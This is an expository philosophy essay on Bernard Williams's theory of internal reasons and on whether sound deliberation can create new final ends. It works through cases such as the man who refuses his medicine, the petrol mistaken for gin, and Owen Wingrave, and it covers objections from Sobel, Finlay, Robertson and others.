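# Internal reasons and whether sound deliberation can generate new final ends

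## Reasons, motivation and final ends

Philosophers of practical reason study how people decide what to do by thinking. In *Practical Reason*, Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) divide the subject's problems into how deliberation moves people to act and which standards apply to it, in particular whether those standards apply to people's ends as well as their means, or only to the means. The British philosopher Bernard Williams's claim about reasons concerns both problems. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, meaning thinking free of factual mistakes and bad inferences, could lead them to it from what already motivates them.

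*Internal and external reasons* (Williams 1979) describes a man who needs a medicine but says, consistently and persuasively, that he has no interest in preserving his health. Williams remarks that people who insist the man has a reason to take it often suspect that at some level he must want to be well. Suppose that suspicion is false. The man knows what the medicine does and what will happen without it, and nothing else he cares about depends on his being well. He thinks it all through without error and still does not care about his health. The dispute is over whether he has a reason to take the medicine, and whether reasoning alone could have made health one of his ends.

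Someone could answer yes to the first question and no to the second, holding that the man has a reason but that no amount of thinking would lead him to be moved by it. If Williams is right, though, the two questions must have the same answer, because what a person could reach by deliberating determines what reasons that person has. The assumptions in the case serve to isolate the question, though Williams grants that they are strong and that observers will seldom know them to be true of anyone.

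### Reasons that favour and reasons that move

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves the agent. A motivating reason is the consideration for which an agent acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and may also be the Chancellor's motivating reason. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Helping the company would then be her motivating reason, but it is not a normative reason for her, as Chancellor, to introduce the tax.

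Derek Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, uses one story to show that motivating and normative reasons can each exist without the other. A hotel guest falsely believes that the building is on fire and jumps into the canal. His false belief gave him a motivating reason to jump, but he had no normative reason to do so. If the canal was frozen and he failed to notice, he also had a normative reason not to jump, but it could not motivate him because he did not know about it. Parfit adds that the jump may still have been rational, since in his usage reasons depend on the facts and rationality depends on what the person believes. The man with the medicine does not have this excuse, because his beliefs are true.

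So the question is whether he has any normative reason, however slight, to take the medicine; everyone agrees that he lacks a motivating one. A reason can be outweighed and still count. That a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, even if the embarrassment it will cause someone is a stronger reason not to. Williams says much the same about his own notion of a reason: a person can have reason to do many things which he has stronger reasons not to do. Denying that the man has a reason therefore means claiming that nothing about his health counts, for him, in favour of taking the medicine, not just that something else matters more.

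### Kinds of end

David Schmidtz, in *Choosing Ends*, defines ends descriptively, as the things people do pursue, whether or not they ought to. He distinguishes three kinds with the example of a two-mile run. If someone runs just to be out running, the run is a final end, pursued for its own sake. If she runs in order to be healthy, it is an instrumental end, a means to something further. If she runs because she wants some aerobic exercise, it is a constitutive end, because the run is itself the exercise rather than a cause of it. Parfit gives another example of this last relation. When a king's second son wants to become the legitimate heir, his elder brother's death constitutes his achieving that aim rather than causing him to achieve it. The kinds overlap, since a person can run both for the love of it and for her health.

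People's behavior does not always show whether they pursue an end for its own sake or as a means. Parfit imagines a power-hungry businessman who is basking in the sun and says he is doing it for enjoyment. This baffles his acquaintances, since he never does anything because he enjoys it. He then explains that his doctor has warned him to relax or lose his health, and with it his chances of more wealth and power. He is seeking pleasure as a means to those ends.

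The example bears on an old view, which Parfit calls clearly false, that every chain of wants ends in a desire for pleasure or for the avoidance of pain. If the view were true, nobody could gain a new final end, only new means to the one everybody starts with. Someone who wants posthumous fame may well enjoy thinking, while alive, about how later generations will remember him. But, as the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler argued, such pleasure is likely to depend on his wanting the fame for its own sake. People want many different things for their own sake, so we can ask whether they can reason their way to wanting another.

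### Procedural and substantive rationality

Critics who call the man with the medicine irrational could mean two different things. One is that he is procedurally irrational. Procedural rationality is reasoning correctly from what one believes and wants, whatever one ultimately wants. It covers more than choosing effective means. A woman who wants both leisure and professional success may put leisure second because it would frustrate a goal that matters more to her, and, as Wallace and Kiesewetter explain, she can do this without any standard outside her own ends. Many philosophers would go further and discount a desire that rests on a false belief or would not survive calm and informed reflection, but these requirements are still procedural.

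It is a different step to discount even a calm, well-informed person's desire because its object is not worth wanting. This appeals to substantive rationality, which is responsiveness to the reasons there are, and by that standard some final ends can be mistaken in themselves. The man with the medicine is, by stipulation, procedurally faultless, but the parties disagree about whether he is substantively at fault.

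The rule that one should take the necessary means to one's ends is itself an objective norm, as Wallace and Kiesewetter point out, since it would bind people whether or not they wanted to comply with it. Those who accept only procedural standards often regard their position as the cautious one, because objective standards for ends look hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world, while the rule about means seems to need no objective standards. But a general distrust of objective norms is a poor reason to accept this rule while rejecting standards for ends, because the distrust, if sound, would count against the rule too. This argument does not establish that any end is mistaken.

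### Two old claims about reasoning and ends

Philosophers still draw on two much older texts when they argue about whether reasoning could have made health an end. In W. D. Ross's translation of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes, "We deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor does not deliberate whether to heal, nor an orator whether to persuade, nor a statesman whether to produce law and order. Each assumes the end and asks what would produce it, then what would produce that, until he reaches something he can do himself, much as a geometer works backwards through a construction. Taken at face value, this means deliberation starts from ends and never produces one, so it could not have made health an end for the man with the medicine.

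Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that the expression Ross translates as "means" in Aristotle, more literally what is "toward the end", covers both causal means, as a cloak is a way of keeping warm, and constituents, whose existence itself counts as part of realising the end. He also holds that, for Aristotle, finding and specifying the end is partly an intellectual problem. If so, a person who wants to live well can deliberate about what living well consists in, and in a later book Aristotle describes the man of practical wisdom as deliberating about what conduces to the good life in general. Aristotle's earlier examples fit this reading too. A doctor, as a doctor, takes healing for granted, but the same person can still ask whether to go on being a doctor.

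Aristotle also allowed that ends can be criticized. He held that each person wishes for what seems good to him. A good man sees correctly what is worth wishing for, while a bad man may wish for anything, much as different things are wholesome for a diseased body than for a healthy one. So even on the narrow reading, Aristotle limits what deliberation can do but leaves open that some ends are wrong.

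David Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He considers each kind of reasoning in turn. Demonstration, as in mathematics, concerns relations between ideas and moves nobody by itself; a merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt. Reasoning about causes shows a person what leads to what, but if he is indifferent to both the cause and the effect, learning that one produces the other doesn't move him. The impulse comes from a passion, Hume's word for desires and emotions alike, and reason only directs it.

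Hume also argues that a passion cannot contradict reason, because it does not represent anything and so cannot be false. He allows that people may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when they choose inadequate means to their end, but even then the fault lies in the judgement. He notoriously concludes that it is not against reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

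This argument is less secure than the one before it. Hume says that an angry man's anger has no more reference to any other object than his being thirsty or more than five foot high, which is hard to believe, since people are usually angry with someone about something. Parfit starts from the opposite premise, that all desires have objects, and looks to facts about those objects for reasons to have or not have a desire. A follower of Hume can reply that wanting a thing does not involve asserting anything about it, and so is not an error. This reply protects the claim that desires are never false, but it does not settle whether they can be wrong in some other way.

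Hume can also explain why people feel that reason must favor taking the medicine. He lists the love of life among the calm passions, instincts that disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for conclusions of reason. Most people have this passion, but the man in the example does not. Others would therefore mistake his lack of a feeling they have never noticed in themselves for a failure to reason.

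It is uncertain how far the historical Hume held the views now named after him. Williams calls the simple theory, on which any desire that an act would serve yields a reason for it, "sub-Humean" because he thinks Hume's own views were more complex. Wallace and Kiesewetter raise the possibility that Hume was sceptical about all practical reason, including reasoning about means. Constantine Sandis, in *Hume and the Debate on ‘Motivating Reasons’*, concludes that Hume cannot be made to take part in some of the modern debates. Hume's claim that reason alone cannot motivate leaves open that reasoning from an existing motivation could produce a new one. Williams, who accepts Hume's basic point, says this happens routinely.

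Later in the *Treatise*, Hume used this claim to argue that morals cannot derive from reason, since morals influence what people do and reason by itself does not. His premise about the influence of morals belongs to the debate over moral judgement internalism, which is separate from the debate over reasons internalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) distinguishes the two. Reasons internalism is the view that a person has a normative reason to act only if sound deliberation from that person's existing motivations could lead to the act. Moral judgement internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be morally required has some motivation to do it.

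### Three tests for a new final end

People constantly acquire new ends in a trivial sense, as when someone who wants tea forms the end of boiling water. To judge whether reasoning can do more than this, it helps to ask three questions about any end that seems new.

1. Derivation: could the person infer the end from ends he already had, together with facts?
2. Dependence: would the end lapse if he dropped the old one?
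3. Content: is the end more than a detailed version of an old one?

The man's desire to boil water can be derived from his desire for tea, and it lapses as soon as he decides against tea. A desire to run two miles for exercise lapses in the same way, and it also fails on content, since running two miles is just a specific way to exercise. Hume describes the pattern behind the dependence test when he says that actions willed purely as means must become indifferent to a person once he learns that they will not produce the effect. Ceasing to want the effect should have the same result. People can carry on out of habit, so the test applies to someone who notices the change and reasons without error.

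An end would be new in the fullest sense if nobody could derive it from the person's old ends, if it would outlast them, and if it had its own content. But the lack of a derivation also makes it doubtful that reasoning produced the end rather than just preceding it. An end that does follow closely from the old ones is apt to look like an extension of one of them.

Schmidtz's example of Kate, who becomes a surgeon, shows that the tests can give different results. In one version, she wants to be a surgeon only for the prestige. She can derive this end from her old end of prestige, and its content is different, since surgery is not a kind of prestige. But if she stops caring about prestige, she loses her grounds for becoming a surgeon, so by the dependence test she has no new final end.

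In another version of the case, Kate as a teenager wanted to settle on some career or other. She concluded that surgery would give her the career she wanted, and she came to pursue it as an end in itself. Her new end still derives from the old one, but more loosely, because the same starting point might have led her to law or teaching. The answer on dependence is now the opposite of the earlier one, since her commitment to surgery persists after she has settled on a career and no longer has that aim to pursue. Schmidtz calls the teenage aim a maieutic end, one that a person achieves by coming to have other ends. Whether the two ends differ in content is arguable. A critic can say that being a surgeon is just having a career with the details filled in. Schmidtz's answer is that the teenager's end was to choose a career goal, and that Kate at medical school is no longer choosing one. Surgery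 therefore counts as an extension of her old end if derivation decides the matter, but as a new end if dependence does.

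## Williams's test for having a reason

How far reasoning can change a person's ends depends on what counts as reasoning, and Williams takes a broad view of it. In *Internal and external reasons*, he starts from a theory that counts very little as reasoning and corrects it step by step.

### The sub-Humean model and the bottle of petrol

On the sub-Humean theory, a person has a reason to do something if and only if he has some desire that doing it would serve. One version requires that the action really serve the desire, while the other requires only that the person believe it will.

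A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. Williams finds it very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the stuff with tonic and drink it, and natural to say that he thinks he has a reason but has none. Neither version of the model gives this answer. If he only has to believe that the action will serve a desire, he has a reason, because he believes that drinking will get him his gin. If the action must really serve a desire, he still has a reason, because he also wants to drink what is in this bottle, and drinking it would satisfy that desire.

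Williams doesn't think we can show that the man has a reason to drink by pointing out that his desire and belief would explain his drinking, just as they would if the bottle held gin. That argument treats internal reasons as only a matter of explanation. Williams thinks they also concern the agent's rationality, so what others can truly say about the man's reasons should be something he could come to say himself by thinking the matter through. Williams does allow that the man who drinks is acting rationally relative to his false belief, much as Parfit allows this of the hotel guest who jumps.

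Williams replaces the model with four propositions about internal reason statements. These are statements that someone has a reason, where having the reason is understood to depend on that person's motivations. He calls the full set of those motivations the agent's subjective motivational set, or S.

1. An internal reason statement is false if S lacks an appropriate element.
2. An element of S gives no reason for an act if the element itself depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong in thinking that the act would help to satisfy it.
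3. People can be mistaken about their internal reasons. They may believe in one they do not have, and they may have one without knowing it.
4. People can discover their internal reasons by deliberating.

A person can have a reason without knowing it, sometimes because she is ignorant of a fact. If a woman would love to see an old friend, and he is sitting in the café she is walking past, she has a reason to go in even if she doesn't know he is there. But Williams thinks the unknown fact has to bear fairly closely and immediately on what she does. If it is more remote, we say only that she would have a reason if she knew. He does not try to specify exactly how close the connection must be.

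In other cases the person does not know about something in S. An unconscious desire gives a person a reason to act only if the act could answer a deliberative question based partly on that desire. A man who keeps losing the keys to his father's house may do so out of buried resentment. The resentment would then explain why he loses the keys, but it would not give him a reason to lose them, because losing them is related to the resentment only symbolically.

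### What S contains and what counts as deliberation

Williams uses "desire" as a formal term for anything in S, and warns that the word makes people forget how much S can hold. It can include dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties, and projects that embody a person's commitments. Tubert (2016) mentions an ambition to be a great writer and a craving for chocolate ice cream in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*. Nothing in S has to be selfish. Queloz (2024) points out in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance* that Williams was responding to a paper by Martin Hollis about desire and reason. This may partly explain why desire is so prominent in the essay.

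A person can deliberate from S without thinking about it. Someone who believes that every human being deserves equal consideration takes this, by itself, as a reason to help a stranger. He would misunderstand his own belief if he added that he happens to have a disposition to care about such things. Williams accepts this in his later notes, where he says that the disposition in S just is a disposition to think "that is a reason for me" and to act on the thought. Queloz compares the disposition to our eyes, which we need in order to see but which do not appear in what we see. This answers the complaint that Williams makes moral people preoccupied with themselves, but it does not change his claim that someone without the disposition would lack the reason.

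On the sub-Humean model, a desire relates to an action only as an end to its causal means. Williams finds this too narrow, and he adds that merely discovering what causes what is not in itself practical reasoning. A traveller reasons practically when, for example, she concludes that she has reason to go by train because it is the cheapest or most pleasant way to reach her destination. Other elements of her S, such as how much she minds spending money, control this judgement.

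He also counts several quite different kinds of thinking as deliberation. People can work out an order in which to satisfy several wants. When wants conflict and no ordering will help, they can consider which matters most to them, without assuming that satisfying each want yields some amount of a single good such as pleasure. They can also look for what Williams calls constitutive solutions, as when someone who wants entertainment decides what would make for an entertaining evening.

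Williams gives the example of an entertaining evening only half a sentence, so a fuller version may help. Suppose Nora has Friday night free and wants to be entertained. Her S also contains affection for her brother, a taste for quick verbal comedy, a liking for good dinners and a dislike of late nights, but no desire to go anywhere in particular. She asks herself what an entertaining evening would be. She considers a film but remembers being bored by the last few. Lately she has enjoyed laughing at something in company, so she concludes that a night at a comedy club with her brother would be entertaining. The night at the club would itself be the entertainment, just as a run is itself exercise.

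She would also like a proper dinner, so she plans to eat first and go to the late show afterward. She dislikes late nights, but she decides that her brother's company matters more this time. She then compares the taxi with the bus and chooses the bus, which stops outside the club. She concludes that she has reason to book two seats and books them.

All four propositions apply to her. If she cared about neither entertainment nor her brother, and nothing else in her S led to the club, she would have no reason to book. If the club closed last month, she has no reason to set out for it, even if she believes it is still open. If her favourite comedian is making an unannounced appearance there, she has a further reason to go that she does not know about. She found her reason to book by deliberating. Judged by derivation, dependence and content, the night at the club is a more specific version of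 the entertainment she wanted from the start, not a new final end.

That is one example, though, and Williams insists that S is not fixed. Deliberation can remove a desire by exposing the false belief behind it, and he allows that imagination can create new desires. His test for having a reason therefore does not assume that people finish deliberating with the same final ends they started with.

### What "only if" commits him to

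Williams restated the test several times and, according to Queloz, preferred his 2001 wording. On that wording, an agent A has a reason to φ, where φ is any action, only if "there is a sound deliberative route from A's subjective motivational set" (S) "to A's φ-ing".

Unlike the sub-Humean model, which gave a necessary and sufficient condition ("if and only if"), this formulation gives only a necessary one ("only if"). It can therefore show that someone lacks a reason but cannot show by itself that anyone has one. If no sound route leads from a man's S to taking his medicine, then on this view he has no reason to take it. If a sound route leads from a sadist's S to an act of cruelty, the test leaves open whether the sadist has a reason to be cruel. Williams (1995), in *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, first published in 1989, says that the condition is "at least" necessary. He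 thought it was probably sufficient too, but treated that as a further question. Believers in external reasons hold that a person can have a reason without any such route, and the necessary condition is enough to contradict them.

In the 1989 essay Williams asks whether A *could reach* the conclusion by a sound route, while in 2001 he asks only whether such a route exists. The later wording better fits his claims about people who could not in practice follow the route. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, observes that the relevant facts are often undiscovered and that much of the deliberation would be impractical for real people. Williams wants the sense of "reason" in which someone can say, looking back, that she had a reason all along but never had grounds to suspect it.

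The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as a counterfactual test, because it concerns what would move people under certain conditions rather than what moves them now. Other philosophers have proposed different conditions. Richard Brandt's was that the person has completed what he called cognitive psychotherapy, and John McDowell's was that the person is ideally virtuous. The more a theorist builds into the condition, the fewer reasons the test rules out. Anyone would care about justice if he were ideally virtuous, whatever he cares about now. The results of Williams's test therefore depend heavily on what he counts as "sound" deliberation.

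### Why facts count and prudence does not

Williams corrects the man's belief about the petrol in the bottle before asking what he has reason to do, but he does not correct a smoker's indifference to his own old age or a bully's indifference to his victims. In the 1989 essay, he raises the obvious objection himself, asking why we may alter an agent's factual assumptions and reasoning but not insert prudential and moral considerations.

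Williams answers that every rational deliberator already has in his S a general interest in being correctly informed and reasoning correctly, so correcting his facts and logic serves an interest he already has. Adding prudence or morality would impose something from outside, except on people who already care about them, as most people do. Williams says that anyone who thinks moral constraints are part of rational deliberation itself "cannot get that conclusion for nothing" and has to argue for it.

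Sobel turns this remark against him. Williams gives no argument that every rational agent has an interest in being correctly informed, so he too seems to want a conclusion without arguing for it. He may think that belief aims at truth, so anyone who has beliefs must want true ones. That could perhaps be made into an argument, but he would surely expect a moralist in the same position to spell it out. There also seem to be exceptions, at least on particular points, since some people would rather not open the letter with their test results.

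Sobel argues that even if everyone did want to be well informed, this would not show that being informed is part of deliberating soundly, though on Williams's own view it might show that everyone has a reason to *become* informed. Similarly, if all rational people preferred looking at great works of art to looking at poor imitations, sound deliberation still would not require looking at great art while deliberating. A person's motivations might determine what reasons she has without determining what counts as thinking well about them. I doubt that Williams has an answer to this objection in the argument as he states it.

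Sobel agrees with Williams that sound deliberation requires true factual premises but not prudence or morality. However, he wants a defence of this view that does not depend on what happens to be in anyone's S. He says he believes there is one, but he does not give it.

The petrol case suggests a possible defence of correcting a man's beliefs but not adding to his concerns. The man wants gin, not whatever he takes to be gin, so when we correct his belief, we help him get what he already wants. If we gave him a concern for his old age, we would be giving him something new to want. This defence does not require a general interest in the truth. A man may not want to know what is in the letter from the hospital, but if he wants to see his daughter married next year, the letter's contents bear on what he has reason to do about that.

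Williams therefore has a rationale for treating facts and prudence differently, but it depends on his premise that reasons must start from a person's existing ends. It counts something as a correction only if it serves ends the person already has. A philosopher who thinks that indifference to one's own future pain is itself a failure of reasoning will object that this assumes what is in dispute. That objection seems right, because the asymmetry follows from Williams's premise and gives it no independent support.

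A problem with Williams's soundness requirement would not show that external reasons exist. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* describes a neutral strategy for critics, who could try to show that Williams's commitment to rationally sound deliberative routes makes his view fail on its own terms. They would not need to take a position on whether there are any external reasons.

### Needing something and not wanting it

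People naturally say that someone has a reason to get what he needs, just because he needs it. Williams could agree if he let S contain needs as well as motivations, but he limits S to motivations. So he has to say that the man who does not care about his health has no reason, in the internal sense, to take his medicine.

Few people are completely indifferent to what they need. Someone who doesn't care about sleep itself probably still wants to drive home without crashing, and could reason soundly from that desire to going to bed. Williams's conclusion applies only when no such reasoning is available to the person.

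The conclusion may still seem hard to accept. Someone who thinks that people's needs give them reasons, whether or not they care about those needs, would do better to reject the test openly than to add needs to S. If needs were added, S would no longer be a stock of things that can move the agent, and a critic could ask to add the demands of justice on the same grounds.

### The angry squash player

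Asking what a person would do if she reasoned better is risky, because the improvement may remove the reason she actually has. Philosophers call this the conditional fallacy. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, takes his definition from Robert Johnson. Roughly, someone commits the fallacy by analysing a claim in terms of what would happen if some condition held, while overlooking that the condition itself would interfere with the result.

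In *Internal Reasons*, Smith (1995) adapts an example from Gary Watson. A woman suffers such a humiliating defeat at squash that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake her opponent's hand. But if the actual woman walks over, she will be unable to stop herself from hitting her opponent. She has reason to leave the court and calm down, while her fully rational counterpart has no reason to do that because she is already calm.

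Smith's remedy is to treat the fully rational self as an adviser instead of an example to copy. The angry woman's fully rational self would want her to leave, given how angry she is. In a joint paper, Philip Pettit and Smith go further and say that the woman has no reason at all to walk over and shake hands. The example does not require this, because one could say that courtesy gives her a reason to go over but the danger to her opponent outweighs it.

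The squash player refutes the view that people have a reason to do something only if they would want to do it once they were fully informed and fully rational. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, argues that Williams never held this view. A sound deliberative route requires the agent to be informed and rational only about what bears on the action in question. For example, someone may have a reason to go to the library to look something up. He would have no reason to go if he knew everything, but he can conclude that he should go if he knows only that he is ignorant and that his ignorance will be bad for him.

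The same treatment works for the man with the bottle, who presumably has a reason to find out what is in it. He can conclude that he has this reason if he learns that he may be wrong about the contents without also learning that they are petrol. The squash player can reason while still angry, because Williams's test does not require deliberation to calm her first. She can conclude that she should leave because she cannot trust herself near her opponent, provided that her S includes some motivation to avoid hurting people or getting into trouble.

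Sobel thinks the problem is more serious. He calls a reason fragile if a person would lose it by becoming ideally informed, and he imagines a food with a taste so singular that people are glad to have tried it once and never want it again. Someone who has tasted it would advise others to try it, but considering the taste itself could never move anyone to do so. Robertson replies that a person's reason to try the food is the fact that it has a singular taste he has never experienced, not the taste itself. He can know this fact, and act on it, before he has eaten any. Her reply seems convincing.

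Robertson is less sure what to say about a case of her own. Emma has a brain configuration that makes her unable to deliberate soundly about anything. A pill would correct this, but it causes extreme and eternal pain to anyone who can deliberate soundly in even a single case. Intuitively, Emma has a reason to take the pill. Yet a version of Emma who could deliberate soundly about the pill, and about nothing else, would want to avoid it. Robertson calls the case contrived, but she also reads Williams as claiming that his condition holds necessarily, and a contrived case is a fair objection to a claim of that kind.

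An adviser can handle Emma's case because the adviser does not have to take the pill. Tubert proposes that a person has a reason to do something in her circumstances if and only if a version of her who deliberates soundly would advise her to do it. Her circumstances include what she can do and her unmotivated desires, which are desires that do not rest on other desires. If someone wakes up longing to be at the beach, that desire is unmotivated. Her desire to take the number 5 bus is motivated, since it rests on the longing and on her belief that the bus goes to the beach. The adviser has to respect the longing but can discard the desire to take the bus if the bus goes somewhere else. Without some rule like this, an adviser who recommended *War and Peace* to Jane, who enjoys Russian novels, would have to recommend it equally to Mike, who does not enjoy novels at all.

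Tubert offers this as a way of capturing Williams's idea, but it is narrower in one respect. She holds unmotivated desires constant, on the ground that nobody can rationally criticize a desire that does not depend on other desires, whereas Williams lets deliberation add elements to S and remove them. If the adviser may never question an unmotivated desire, the wording of the test rules out reflection on a person's final ends, and wording should not settle that issue. The adviser should start from the person's S and accept any conclusion that sound deliberation supports, including changes to S.

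The adviser should also remain imaginary. Hyun discusses a test on which people have a reason to do something only if an ideal conversation with a wise adviser would leave them motivated to do it. In his example, Ms. Introvert is lonely and has an excellent reason to call an old friend, but even the shortest conversation exhausts her. After talking to the adviser, she would be too exhausted to want to call.

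The following wording handles all these cases. A person has a reason to do something only if an imagined adviser, starting from that person's S and making no relevant mistake of fact or reasoning, would conclude that the person should do it. The facts the adviser considers include the person's ignorance, temper and other limitations. On this test, the squash player can have a reason to leave the court, and Emma can have a reason to take the pill.

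The change weakens the link between having a reason and being able to act on it, since Emma's own sound deliberation may be unable to lead her to take the pill. Sobel concludes that anyone who adopts the adviser model must drop the requirement that a person's reasons be able to explain her actions. Tubert thinks she can keep a refined form of it. Williams could not easily give up the requirement, because his argument against external reasons relies on it.

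## Williams's argument that there are no external reasons

Williams has to show why having a reason should depend on what a person could be moved to do. His main answer is that people act for reasons, and those reasons explain what they did. In 1989 he listed two basic motivations for his view, but Sobel points out that the second is another application of this same point.

### Owen Wingrave

In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams discusses Henry James's story about Owen Wingrave, whose family want him to join the army. All his male ancestors were soldiers, and his family tell him that family pride requires him to be one too. Owen has no wish to join and hates everything about military life. Williams imagines the family telling Owen that there is a reason for him to enlist. They would not take this back if they learned that nothing in his S could lead him, by deliberating, to do it.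 They also don't suspect that deep down he wants to be a soldier, so they must mean that he has an external reason.

Kant held that some "oughts" apply to people whatever they want, and he took these to be demands of morality. But an external reason need not be moral, and could concern family pride or a person's own health. Williams also leaves open whether having a reason to do something is the same as its being true that one ought to do it.

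On the usual reading, he argues against the Wingraves as follows.

1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, then he could enlist for that reason, and it would then explain his enlisting.
2. Only something in Owen's S can explain what he intentionally does.
3. An external reason to enlist is one that Owen would have even if nothing in his S could lead him to enlist.
4. So an external reason could not explain his enlisting, and there are no external reasons.

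The first premise is consistent with people often failing to act on their reasons. It requires only that they could act on them, as the Chancellor could introduce her sugar tax in order to reduce child obesity.

Williams supports the second premise by asking what would explain Owen's enlisting. Even if there is a reason for Owen to join, that fact alone could not explain his joining, because it was just as true while he was refusing, so something about him must have changed.

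### What Owen would come to believe

Williams accepts that Owen's coming to believe what his family told him could explain his enlisting. He also grants that a person who believes that family honour is a reason to act will normally have some motivation to act on it, allowing for weakness of will. But a man with this belief is disposed to act for the sake of family honour, and to approve and disapprove accordingly. These dispositions belong to S, so Owen would now have an internal reason to enlist. The explanation would be the same as for any other man who enlists because he cares about his family's honour, and it would not help us understand what an external reason is.

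Williams asks how Owen could have come to believe that he has a reason to enlist. A moving speech from his family might give him the belief and the motivation together. But such a speech could also win him over to something he had no reason to do, so someone who believes in external reasons will require that Owen become motivated because he comes to believe the claim, and that he believe it because he is thinking about the matter correctly. Williams concludes that the external claim must imply roughly that if Owen deliberated rationally, he would become motivated to enlist, whatever motivations he started with.

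Williams sees no way for Owen to have an external reason to enlist. If Owen could reason his way to enlisting from something already in his motivational set, he already had an internal reason, and if he could not, he has nothing to reason from.

A critic could reply that rational people have a general disposition to do whatever they believe they have reason to do. Owen's belief that he has a reason to enlist would then be enough to move him to enlist. Williams answers that this only postpones the problem, because the disposition explains what Owen will do once he has the belief, but not what the content of the belief is or how it could be true.

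On Williams's view, the Wingraves can still, for example, call Owen selfish or inconsiderate, or tell him that everyone would be happier if he enlisted. But Williams thinks that when people insist that someone has a reason to act, they mean to accuse that person of irrationality, and he calls this accusation bluff if nothing in the person's subjective motivational set (S) supports it.

Williams adds that the example is awkward for believers in external reasons. Most of them would presumably say that the Wingraves are wrong and that family pride gives Owen no reason to enlist. But the Wingraves use "reason" in the same sense as people whose claims about external reasons are, on this view, true. And the Wingraves almost certainly don't mean that rational deliberation would lead Owen to enlist.

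This shows that something is wrong with the proposed meaning, but Williams himself proposed it. A believer in external reasons can say that the Wingraves mean only that the family's tradition counts in favour of Owen's enlisting, and that they are wrong about this. Parfit and T. M. Scanlon, whose replies come in the next section, take "counts in favour of" as basic and do not define it by what anyone would be moved to do.

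### Two senses of "can be motivated"

Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, catalogues the objections to the usual reading and finds them serious. On that reading, Williams's argument relies on the claims that family honour is a reason for Owen to enlist only if it can motivate him to enlist, and that it can motivate him only if something in his S could bring this about. The argument is valid only if "can" has the same sense in both claims. Saying that something can motivate Owen means that it would do so under certain conditions, so we need to know what those conditions are.

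If the condition is that Owen's S stays exactly as it is, the second claim is plausible, but the first is too strong even for Williams. He allows that someone can have a reason and be unmoved by it only because they have not used their imagination enough. If it is enough that family honour would have moved Owen had he been different in some way, the first claim is easy to accept, but the second is absurd. With a different upbringing he might have loved the army, whatever is in his S now.

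Sobel reaches a similar result. Someone with no interest in counting blades of grass might acquire one through radical brain surgery and then count them because of whatever can be said for doing so. If this possibility is enough to meet the requirement that reasons be able to explain actions, the requirement rules out very little. Williams could add that the person must become motivated by deliberating soundly from the S he actually has. This would rule out external reasons, but it would also turn the requirement into reasons internalism, so Williams could no longer use it to argue for that view.

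Many commentators have looked for a sense of "can" between these extremes. One proposal is that a reason must be something that would motivate Owen if he were fully rational. Many philosophers regard this as a platitude, including some whom Williams would count as opponents. But the second claim then implies that a fully rational Owen could be moved only by what he can reach from his present motivations. Someone who thinks that rational people care about their own future pain will deny this, because she thinks that a man who lacks this concern is less than fully rational and would acquire it if he became so. To rule this out, Williams would have to assume that rationality is purely procedural, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

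On another proposal, a reason must be something that would motivate Owen if he deliberated soundly from his S. But then there seems to be little reason to accept the first claim, since people ordinarily think that their moral and prudential reasons don't depend on what would motivate them after such deliberation. The second claim is also doubtful if S contains only desires and similar states, because a belief may be able to motivate someone without any earlier desire. Finlay quotes R. Jay Wallace's point that we can't know what causes what before we have experience of it, so we have no general ground for saying that reflection by itself could never produce a new motivation.

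Even if every motivation requires a desire, the person need not have had that desire before starting to deliberate. Thinking about something might arouse a desire for it that did not derive from any earlier one. The claim that all motivation involves desire is compatible with this possibility, though it is often taken to rule it out. The possibility matters a good deal to whether people can reason their way to new final ends.

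Williams could avoid these problems by letting S include all of a person's dispositions, including the disposition to be moved by certain thoughts. The second claim would then be true but trivial, since anyone moved by a thought must already have been capable of being moved by it. Parfit remarks that no externalist would mind conceding this. The argument would then depend entirely on the first claim, which would amount to saying that there are no external reasons.

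### Reasons as explanations

Finlay doubts that Williams spent more than twenty years defending such a weak argument, and he offers a different reading. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the reasons that justify an action are the desires and beliefs that cause it. Finlay thinks Williams starts from this idea and corrects it to deal with cases like the man who mistakes petrol for gin.

The correction is to consider what a person would do without his false beliefs and ignorance. On this account, a fact is a reason for someone to act if it explains why he would be motivated to act after deliberating soundly. The fact that a glass contains gin is a reason for a man to drink from it because it explains why he would want to drink from it after sound deliberation. Finlay adds that the person must be able to discover this explanation himself. What he knows about his own S then serves as his evidence.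 On Finlay's account, Nora was gathering evidence about what she would choose after sound deliberation when she planned her Friday night by recalling what had recently bored and amused her.

This explains why Williams denies that buried resentment gives a man a reason to lose his father's keys. A man who is unaware of his resentment cannot use it as evidence of what he would do. On the usual reading, Williams cares only about what could move people, so he would have no grounds for excluding the resentment.

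To believe that he has an external reason to enlist, Owen would have to believe that his family's tradition explains why he would be motivated to enlist after sound deliberation, regardless of what is in his subjective motivational set (S). He has no evidence for this, because all his evidence about what would move him comes from his own psychology, where he finds only loathing for the army. It doesn't help that believing it would move him. Finlay compares the suggestion that this does help to Baron Munchausen's story of pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Owen could use the same reasoning to conclude, with equal justification, that he had an external reason to do anything.

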